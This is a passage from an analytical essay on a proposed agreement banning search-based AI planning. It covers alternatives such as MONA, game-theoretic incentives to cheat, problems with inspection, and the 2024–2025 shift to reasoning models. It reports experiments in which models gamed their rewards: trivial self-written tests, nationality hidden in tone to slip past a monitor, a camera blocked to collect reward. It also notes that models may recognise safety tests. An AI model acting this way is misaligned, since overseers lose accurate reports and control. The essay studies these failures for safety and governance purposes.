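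Imitating people falls behind search where people are far from the best possible performance. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict the moves of expert Go players. It predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitation also offers little in a new field where nobody has yet done the work well.

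### Rewarding only the next step

Another substitute keeps reinforcement learning but shortens its horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is trained to choose each action to maximise the sum of the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it is trained to maximise only r_I + r_A, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the overseer, and training gives it no reason to set up a trick that brings reward several steps later.

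In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, which gives up long-horizon optimisation, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

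A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this and scored about as high as possible without knowing the nationality. MONA earned less reward, but the difference came from using nationality, which the developer had tried to forbid.

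The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could get rewarded for pushing in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, so a developer with poor overseers gives up more by adopting MONA.

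Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to perform worse on tasks where the best strategies look wrong to experts. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled professionals but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

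The result depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model again made hidden use of nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MONA reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on actual outcomes.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. The case for using it despite what developers give up has since grown stronger. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that modern agents often cheat on the tests that check their work, sometimes after being told not to. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI.

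An agreement that relied on MONA would have to permit forecasts that people make before seeing the outcome, because the draft clause forbids choosing plans by their results more than 30 days ahead and a MONA overseer may look years ahead. The agreement would also have to cover use after training, when a customer could still add a grader.

### Sealing the agent in a room

Cohen's boxed agent gives up less than it may seem to. It counts only the reward it receives before the operator leaves a sealed room, but its search during an episode is unrestricted. It could look for a proof, design a circuit or draft a contract, and the operator would carry the result out. The agent might understand well how its advice would change the world, so the case for its safety rests on its incentives.

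The losses come from delay and from the way the operator sets the reward. If each visit takes an hour, the agent can exchange information with the world 24 times a day, compared with 1,440 times for an agent that issues one command a minute. It would therefore be worse at trading, defending a network and running a warehouse. The operator must also set the reward for a ten-year business plan before leaving the room, when nobody knows how the plan will turn out. The agent therefore gains by making the plan persuasive, and the quality of its advice depends on how well the operator can judge that advice. It is much safer to ask for a proof that a computer can check.

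### Answering questions without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part generates theories about what causes the data it has observed, and another uses those theories to calculate the probability of each possible answer to a question. The system outputs only these probabilities and does not choose them for their effect on anyone.

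Such a system could help a laboratory decide which of two explanations of a disease is more likely. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. It would not write and run software for a day or negotiate with a supplier. People would have to ask the questions and carry out the work, so the developer gives up the most where customers pay to have a job done for them.

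*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the guardrail proposal by proving that a filter on the requests sent to a more powerful system cannot reliably block every harmful request. It adds that if the Scientist AI were equally capable and cost about the same to run, there would be little reason to use the untrusted system. This criticism does not apply to using the Scientist AI to answer questions.

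An agreement faces a more awkward problem, because a system that estimates probabilities well is also excellent at grading plans. A user could ask a Scientist AI how likely each of 1,000 plans is to succeed, and have a short program carry out the one it rates most likely. The Scientist AI would be unchanged, but the combined system would plan by search. A signatory that sold a Scientist AI would have to control what customers attach to it.

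### Is exhaustive search worth having?

Participants in the 2022 exchange about planning disagreed about how much a developer would lose by giving up maximisation. The original essay argued that maximisation is wasteful because the system must work to protect its grader from its own search. Its author reported usually considering at most three plans, and relying mostly on the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind.

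A critic replied that someone who picks the best of three plans is still maximising over those three. People consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults. An AI system that matched the achievements of a whole society might need as much search as the society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. The critic also expected a system that maximised to beat one that didn't, given equal starting abilities and resources.

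A third participant argued that forecasts of the distant future are so uncertain that picking the option with the top score mostly selects noise, and that useful systems would instead choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where the constant T sets the amount of randomness. The critic answered that this changes little when one option scores far above another. With T equal to 1 and a gap of ten points, the system picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. If avoiding shutdown scores that much higher than accepting it, the system will almost always avoid shutdown.

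Braun's figures support part of each position. Tree search never examines every plan, and the first 100 simulations bring half the gain, so a good supply of candidates accounts for much of the benefit. But the network is still 795 rating points stronger with 100,000 simulations than with 100, which implies that the stronger version would score about 99% in a match between the two. The critic is right about competition wherever the grader is as reliable as the rules of chess. In MONA's programming experiment the grader was poor, and the model that was optimised harder wrote worse programs. A developer who forgoes search is thus likely to give up most in mathematics, chip design and other work with dependable checks, and less where success is hard to judge.

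### Pricing the sacrifice task by task

A single figure for the value of search would hide these differences. A developer could instead compare the best system the agreement forbids with the best it permits for each job its customers pay for. Both systems should have the same budget, which should cover the wages of any human overseers.

The comparison must use results that neither system's grader produced, such as hidden tests or customers' experience some months later. Otherwise, search will look better than it is, because it selects plans that the grader overrates. The comparison should also measure performance on the job itself rather than on a narrower task. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on chess puzzles. It improved more at tactics than any other version, but its rating in actual games fell by about 260 points.

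The developer then has two ways to respond to a weaker product. It can accept the loss of income, L, or spend an amount K on permitted improvements that close the gap. The sacrifice on that job is the smaller of the two, and the total is the sum over all jobs:

S = Σ min(L, K)

Research on games offers a way to estimate K. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes findings that a program's rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training computation. If each tenfold increase adds g points, closing a gap of d points takes 10^(d/g) times as much training computation. If g is 400, making up the 566 points that search adds to Leela would take about 26 times as much, and making up the 2,130 points it adds to AlphaGo Zero would take about 211,000 times as much. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that training and run-time computation could replace each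 other at a predictable rate in the board game Hex.

These programs searched during training, however, so the formula can estimate the loss from a ban on running search, but not from a ban on learning from it. No one has shown that the same curve holds for running a business.

The following figures are invented, for a developer with yearly sales of $1 billion.

| Job | Sales | Income lost with the weaker product (L) | Yearly cost of closing the gap (K) | Sacrifice |
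|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and summaries | $400 million | $4 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Repairing software | $300 million | $90 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Running supply chains for a year at a time | $300 million | $200 million | No permitted method | $200 million |

The total loss is $234 million, and 85% of it comes from one product. Negotiators could reduce the loss by finding a safe way to do that product's job, perhaps with a human manager approving each month's plan, or by compensating developers who leave the market. A general exemption for commercial use would weaken the agreement far more than necessary.

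The calculation assumes that rivals also comply. A developer whose rival secretly keeps using search could lose far more than L, and the payoff model in the next section must include that loss. Developers also have a motive to exaggerate their sacrifice when asking for exemptions, so an independent laboratory should choose the test tasks and run the comparisons. It would need to repeat them at each review of the clause, because systems with and without search both keep improving.

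## When signatories gain by breaking the agreement

The critic who defended maximisation in the 2022 exchange also argued that if one developer builds an AI system that looks for the highest-scoring plan and another builds one that doesn't, the second system will "lose a fair fight". The critic's example of a fair fight was economic competition between systems that start with equal abilities and resources. The essay's author disagreed, but the chess results support the critic's view when the grader is dependable.

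If only one developer gives up search, the other has an advantage, so both have a reason to want an agreement under which neither uses it. Once that agreement exists, each also has a reason to break it, because a developer that used search while the other did not would gain the same advantage.

### Four payoffs

Suppose two companies have signed the agreement, and each secretly decides whether to comply or cheat. A company that cheats alone gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and a company that complies alone gets S = 0. Each gets R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat.

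| | The other company complies | The other company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 1 |

A company scores higher by cheating whatever the other company does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If both cheat for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have got if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation, T − R, is 2 points. It includes the income a company loses by giving up search, plus any business it could take from a rival that complies.

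A penalty can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability q and the penalty is F, a single act of cheating has no expected gain if qF is at least T − R. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4 points, and with a 10% chance it must be at least 20. A penalty of this size also deters a company that expects its rival to cheat, because cheating too would gain it only one point before the penalty.

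Large penalties are harder to impose on states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty whose members have no technical means of halting one another's AI development. The great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaching it, and damage to their reputation would be the main deterrent.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

The parties can also punish a cheater by ending their own restraint. Suppose the game repeats, and a payoff one period from now is worth d times as much as the same payoff today. A company that always complies gets R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets T for the n periods before the other side finds out, and P in every period after that. Its total is

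[T(1 − dⁿ) + P dⁿ] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where d is the weight a company gives the next period relative to the current one and n is the number of periods cheating stays hidden. With these payoffs, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, complying is worth 30 points, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. A company therefore does better by complying unless it can hide cheating for more than six periods. A less patient company, with d at 0.8, would cheat if it could hide it for four.

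The calculation assumes that retaliation will still hurt the signatory that broke the agreement when it comes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes two writers who doubt this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from an arms control agreement would be too easy, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that building a superintelligent system and using it are the same act, so a country that discovers a rival's project too late cannot respond.

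The payoffs can represent part of this objection. If a secret lead raises the cheater's payoff after discovery from 1 to 2, the longest tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. If the lead raises it to 3 or more, the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two countries that ends by chance. In each round, one of them may develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and the game then ends. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint can last if AGI is unlikely in any one round and mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration. In the simpler model, a 10% chance that all payoffs end after each period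 lowers the effective d from 0.9 to 0.81, which again cuts the tolerable delay to three periods. The threat of retaliation therefore deters best while the system that would end the race still seems far away.

### More than two signatories

If ten parties sign and each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 parties, it is about 36%. For ten parties to have a 95% chance of full compliance, each must have about a 99.5% chance of complying.

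A discovery that makes search more profitable would tempt every party at once, so breaches would tend to happen together. For the same individual reliability, full compliance is therefore more likely than the 60% expected if parties decided independently, but failures are also more likely to involve several parties. A single breach by a leading company could end the agreement, whereas a small developer with little computation may cheat without threatening anyone.

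### When cheating endangers the cheater

A company that cheats risks more than the punishment considered so far. The case for the ban is that a capable long-horizon planner may escape human control, which would harm its builder too. Suppose cheating leads to catastrophe with probability p, and every party loses 20 points in a catastrophe. A company that cheats alone then expects 5 − 20p points. If p is above 10%, this is less than the 3 points it gets when both comply.

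Suppose also that a second cheater adds no danger, perhaps because the first powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cheat alone | Both cheat | Comply alone | Confidence in the other party needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 0 | No confidence is enough |
| 5% | 4 | 0 | −1 | No confidence is enough |
| 11% | 2.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | 83% |
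| 15% | 2 | −2 | −3 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 | −3 | −4 | 33% |

In the last three rows, each company prefers to comply if the other complies and to cheat if the other cheats. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Each company will comply only if it is confident enough that the other will. The required confidence is 1/(20p − 1), which falls as the danger grows.

Assurance is harder with many signatories. If ten parties are each 95% reliable, each can be only 63% sure that the other nine will all comply. If a single cheater does as much harm as in the table, that is enough confidence when the probability of catastrophe is 15%, but not when it is 11%.

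Several recent works reach the same division between prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems in other ways. In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game, a country that accelerates alone is more likely to develop AGI first. Suppose its chance rises from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 10 points and coming second 2. Accelerating alone then gains it 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 points. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from reckless development is below 2.4 points, and a coordination problem if it is above. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead uses the probability of losing control, with a threshold of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control, both measured against a world where nobody builds the system. The threshold is 10% if the harm is nine times the value of winning, and 1% if it is 99 times.

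*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also show why the race would be self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the system, and undermining liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country that accelerates shouldn't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed.

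*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its winner-takes-all model, a catastrophe harms every player, so the harm cancels out when a player compares acting now with waiting, and even an enormous disaster need not deter anyone. In the table, for example, a company whose rival is already cheating always gets exactly one point more by cheating too than by complying alone, however great the danger. If the rival is complying, the danger doesn't cancel out, because it then depends on the company's own choice. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether one party's restraint would prevent a catastrophe or only leave it for someone else to cause.

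The table may also overstate a company's incentive to join a rival in cheating. If each company's planner could escape separately, two cheaters would be more dangerous than one. A comment on the 2026 post makes the same point about misaligned systems built by the losers of a race. With a 15% risk from each planner, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. A company facing a cheater then expects −3 from complying and about −4.6 from cheating too, so it complies whatever its rival does. At risks between about 5% and 10%, each company would prefer to cheat if its rival complied but to comply if its rival cheated, as in the game of chicken.

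It seems more realistic to assume that each search-based planner adds its own risk than that the winner's system alone determines the risk, at least until some system becomes powerful enough to stop the others. This strengthens the case for an agreement, provided the parties accept that the risk is real.

### Disagreement about the danger

Suppose one company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and its rival puts it at 2%, and both think that a second cheater adds nothing to the risk. The rival expects 4.6 points from cheating alone and 3 from mutual compliance, so it cheats. The cautious company would have complied if its rival had, but it expects −4 from complying alone and −3 from cheating, so it cheats too, despite its 20% estimate. It might do the same if it only suspected that its rival thought the risk was low.

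Evidence may not settle the matter, since a capable planner could pass a safety test by recognising that it is being tested. Each developer also has a financial reason to believe that its own system is safer than a rival's. According to the 2026 post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". With the payoffs above, the game changes when the risk is exactly 10%.

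Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a way to see how much such estimates matter. In their model, two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, which is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. They took the 15% from expert surveys. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

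- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A pause would therefore be possible even if a catastrophe were only twice as bad as victory is good. But if a leader puts the risk at 2% and still expects racing to bring the same advantage in speed, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 18. Two governments that agree exactly on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore still face different games if they disagree about how likely it is.

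Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as an objective fact that both states know, and leave differing beliefs for later work. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks and benefits alike. Both models therefore leave out disagreement between states, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These are fairly weak evidence of what a government would give up, since they require little sacrifice from it. As an example of stronger conviction, Finke cites President Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks beliefs of this kind led states to accept nuclear inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive.

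### Close races and trailing competitors

The temptation also depends on how close the competitors are. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 point and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

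Suppose two teams know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth nearly s − 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore deter the follower from trying to overtake by keeping its own safety at 0.3/e. With complete enmity, this is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With half as much enmity, it is 0.6 and the chance is 40%. If neither team leads, both reduce safety to zero.

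Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is equally capable has a reason to cut safety to the minimum, whereas it might cut less if it were unsure. This is a problem for an agreement that relies on inspection, because inspectors might reveal exactly how close the race is.

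The competitor who is behind may be the most likely to cheat. In one case of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states acted alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing state races because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among players of a race game. In each round, unsafe development earned more points than safe development, even if both players chose it, but the risk of disaster accumulated over the race. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety was therefore better for both once the accumulated risk passed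 about 13%, though the temptation to develop unsafely remained in every round.

An agreement can change these incentives without relying only on punishment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that favour cooperation between developers. Four correspond to the payoffs. Shared upside means a high R, shared downside means a low P, low advantage means a low T, and low exposure means an S that isn't too low. The fifth, high trust, means each developer is confident that the others will cooperate.

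In the repeated game with d at 0.9, complying still pays if cheating can stay hidden for up to six periods. Lowering T from 5 to 4 extends that limit to ten periods, and raising R from 3 to 4 instead extends it to thirteen. Sharing the profits from permitted systems might therefore do as much for compliance as faster detection. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that developers' interests conflict more than they do. That would help where T and R favor compliance more than the parties suppose, but not where cheating does pay.

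### What inspectors may reveal

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models secret progress in AI development. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that capability never passes that level. If the risk is low enough, the firms cannot sustain pacing permanently. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable. At high risk, pacing remains stable but racing does not, because a firm whose rival always races does better by slowing down for a while.

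Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system after a fixed delay. At intermediate risk, a firm holds back because its rival would start racing if it discovered a breach. A longer delay lets the cheater build a larger lead before being discovered, so pacing can fail if the delay is too long. The longest delay at which pacing still holds increases with the danger. Using one set of values from their illustrations, but a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formula gives a longest delay of about 0.2 units of time for a disaster rate of 0.7 and about 0.6 for a rate of 0.9. At a rate of 1 or more, pacing holds for any delay.

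In the model, a company earns nothing from hidden progress until it deploys the system, which also reveals the progress. The problem may be worse for search, because a company could profit from using a secret planner for its own trading or research without releasing a product.

Openness shortens the delay, but the information that shows whether a state is complying may also help a rival attack or overtake it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. If any monitoring thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much, the two states will not sign, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

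In the payoff model, each party gets 3 points (R) if both comply and 1 point (P) with no agreement, so the agreement is worth 2 points to each. If the penalty for cheating is 4 points, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a cheater to deter cheating. If the access they need for this exposes secrets worth 2.5 points to a company, complying leaves it with only half a point, less than the 1 point it would get with no agreement.

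The conflict between inspection and secrecy is severe for search-based planning. Inspectors would want to see the programs that run a model, its graders and the number of candidates it considers, all of which a competitor could copy. If inspection also made it easier to steal the trained model, the thief could add search to it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes a related difficulty for countries that try to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Security at AI projects must keep the technology from terrorists while still allowing rival states to observe progress and interfere.

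Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, and give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as an example. Such an evaluator could examine everything and tell the other parties only whether the company was complying. That would shorten the delay without telling rivals who was ahead, which would also reduce the danger Armstrong and colleagues identified. But the other parties would have to trust the evaluator, and states would find that harder than companies in the same country would.

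### Why search is easy to add in secret

Turning a capable language model into a search-based planner takes much less than secretly building a nuclear weapon, which requires uranium or plutonium and large facilities. A developer that already has the model can do best-of-N sampling with a short loop of code around it. If the developer already runs such a loop for permitted work, it may only have to change the grader's instructions to break the agreement, for example from checking whether a program passes its tests to judging which plan would bring the most profit in ten years.

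The computation is also easy to hide. Generating 1,000 answers with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, as in the earlier example, takes about 8 × 10^17 operations. Eight chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about four minutes. The same chips would need about 99 years for a training run of 10^25 operations. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, but a company that only adds search may not need to build anything.

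A small team also has fewer people who might report it. If each member independently has a 5% chance of exposing the project, a team of five has a 23% chance of being exposed and a team of 100 has a 99% chance. By the penalty rule above, the penalty needed to deter the small team is about 9 points, compared with 2 for the large one.

An easy breach doesn't always gain a signatory much, however. A simple search loop adds little if the grader is poor, and good graders for year-long business plans are hard to build. More ambitious methods, such as distilling search, use far more computation and involve more people. But where a good grader exists, a small breach may bring much of the benefit, as a little search did for Braun's chess network.

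A rival that discovers the breach can also add search within days, provided it has a comparable model and grader. The cheater's lead is then short, and the threat of retaliation is strong because every signatory can retaliate quickly. An agreement among developers with similar models would be more stable in this respect than one in which a single developer was far ahead.

A brief lead becomes decisive if the cheater can make it last. The cheater might use the planner to improve its next model, win a market in which customers rarely switch suppliers, or break into a rival's computers. It could also train an ordinary network to imitate the planner's choices, then delete the search program before inspectors arrive.

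## How developers acted when search at run time began to pay, 2024–2025

In September 2024 OpenAI announced a language model that solved many more hard problems when it used more computation to answer them. Four of its competitors released similar models within six months. The payoff model predicts this behavior when companies have no agreement. The companies' earlier promises, and whether any of them waited, give some evidence about how they might treat an agreement.

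### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 and the company's first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average.

| How OpenAI used o1 | Average score |
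|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 74% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| Top answer of 1,000, ranked by a learned scorer | 93% |

Of these three methods, only re-ranking is plainly a search for high-scoring outputs. When o1 gives a single answer, no program compares candidates. The vote picks the most common of 64 answers without judging whether it is correct. If 20 answers give the same wrong number, 15 give the right one and the rest are scattered, the wrong number wins. Re-ranking is best-of-N sampling with N equal to 1,000. It removed nearly three-quarters of the errors that o1 made with a single answer, using about 1,000 times the computation.

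OpenAI built a more elaborate search for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A version of o1 with extra training in programming, called o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs. OpenAI's software grouped together programs that gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs, ranked the groups using a learned scorer and the test results, and submitted 50 programs per problem.

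The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when 50 programs were picked at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the grader did not select enough of them.

### The other companies follow

Alex Irpan, a researcher on an AI safety team, explained in December 2024 why run-time computation was tempting. In the board game Hex, a developer could replace a tenfold increase in training computation with a 15-fold increase in run-time computation. Because training takes far more computation than a single use, Irpan compared this to saving a million dollars by paying one more cent per request. In that example, the extra cents would use up the savings after 100 million requests, so the trade best suits someone with a few valuable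 questions. Irpan expected it to be much less favorable on problems messier than board games, but thought any researcher who believed in scaling should at least check.

Several companies were already doing so.

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
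| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 7 |

Some competitors had started before o1 appeared, so the gaps do not show how long it takes to copy such a model from scratch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted in June 2023 that the company was researching ways to combine language models with search like AlphaZero's.

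ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, had early access to o3. In December 2024 it reported that a preview version solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. Using 1,024 samples took about 172 times as much computation and raised the estimated cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person to do it.

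The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model from the preview and used less run-time computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. The two versions are hard to compare because OpenAI had trained the preview on puzzles from the same benchmark. But the company clearly sold less run-time computation than it had shown it could use, and cost is a more likely reason than caution.

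Anthropic also kept a form of explicit search out of its product. The company's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the equivalent of 256 separate lines of reasoning and a learned scoring model selected an answer. This method scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Customers got only the ordinary version, which reasons in a single sequence for as long as they choose to pay for. Anthropic did not call the parallel version dangerous, and it planned to continue the research.

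### How R1 learned to reason

The most detailed public account of training a reasoning model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe R1-Zero, an experimental model that they trained by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software checked each one and gave it a reward r, and training then made the answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

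A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point while the others earn 0, each right answer scores about 1.73 standard deviations above the group's average and each wrong one about 0.58 below it. Training uses these differences to favour the reasoning that led to right answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being shown how. R1, which also learned from written examples, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

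There is some doubt about how much of this R1 learned on its own. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that the base model's training data may have included text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before o1. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version, so copied reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

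DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers split answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. But a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. When the researchers limited how far the search could extend each branch, it got stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge partial answers reliably. They concluded that tree search could help a finished model at run time, but that using repeated search to make a model improve itself remained a significant challenge.

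OpenAI's results in programming contests suggest the same thing. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 by itself and 2,214 with the full selection procedure. An early version of o3, which had more reinforcement learning and no hand-built selection procedure, reached 2,724. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 396, although OpenAI still sampled 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The model had learned to check its solution by writing a simpler, slower program and comparing the outputs. A ban on explicit search alone would have lowered OpenAI's scores somewhat, but it would not have stopped this progress.

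### Search, learned planning or neither?

At first, outsiders could not tell how o1 worked. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full version. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had first guessed that o1 searched at run time and used a grader to check each step. By December 2024 he had changed his mind, arguing in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that the model might write one long chain of reasoning, and that the searching had happened during reinforcement learning. Later that month ARC Prize speculated that o3 did search at run time, guided by some kind of evaluator.

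Researchers also use the word "search" in different ways. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a plan for reproducing o1, groups best-of-N sampling with tree search and puts step-by-step revision of one answer in a separate category. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as a model with no explicit search algorithm that was trained to do "implicit search" in its reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers likewise credit R1 with "in-context search abilities". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper, gave Science News the more modest explanation that training can move the correct answer to first place if it is already among the base model's 15 most likely guesses. A model that had only learned to guess better would not need to compare options when it answers.

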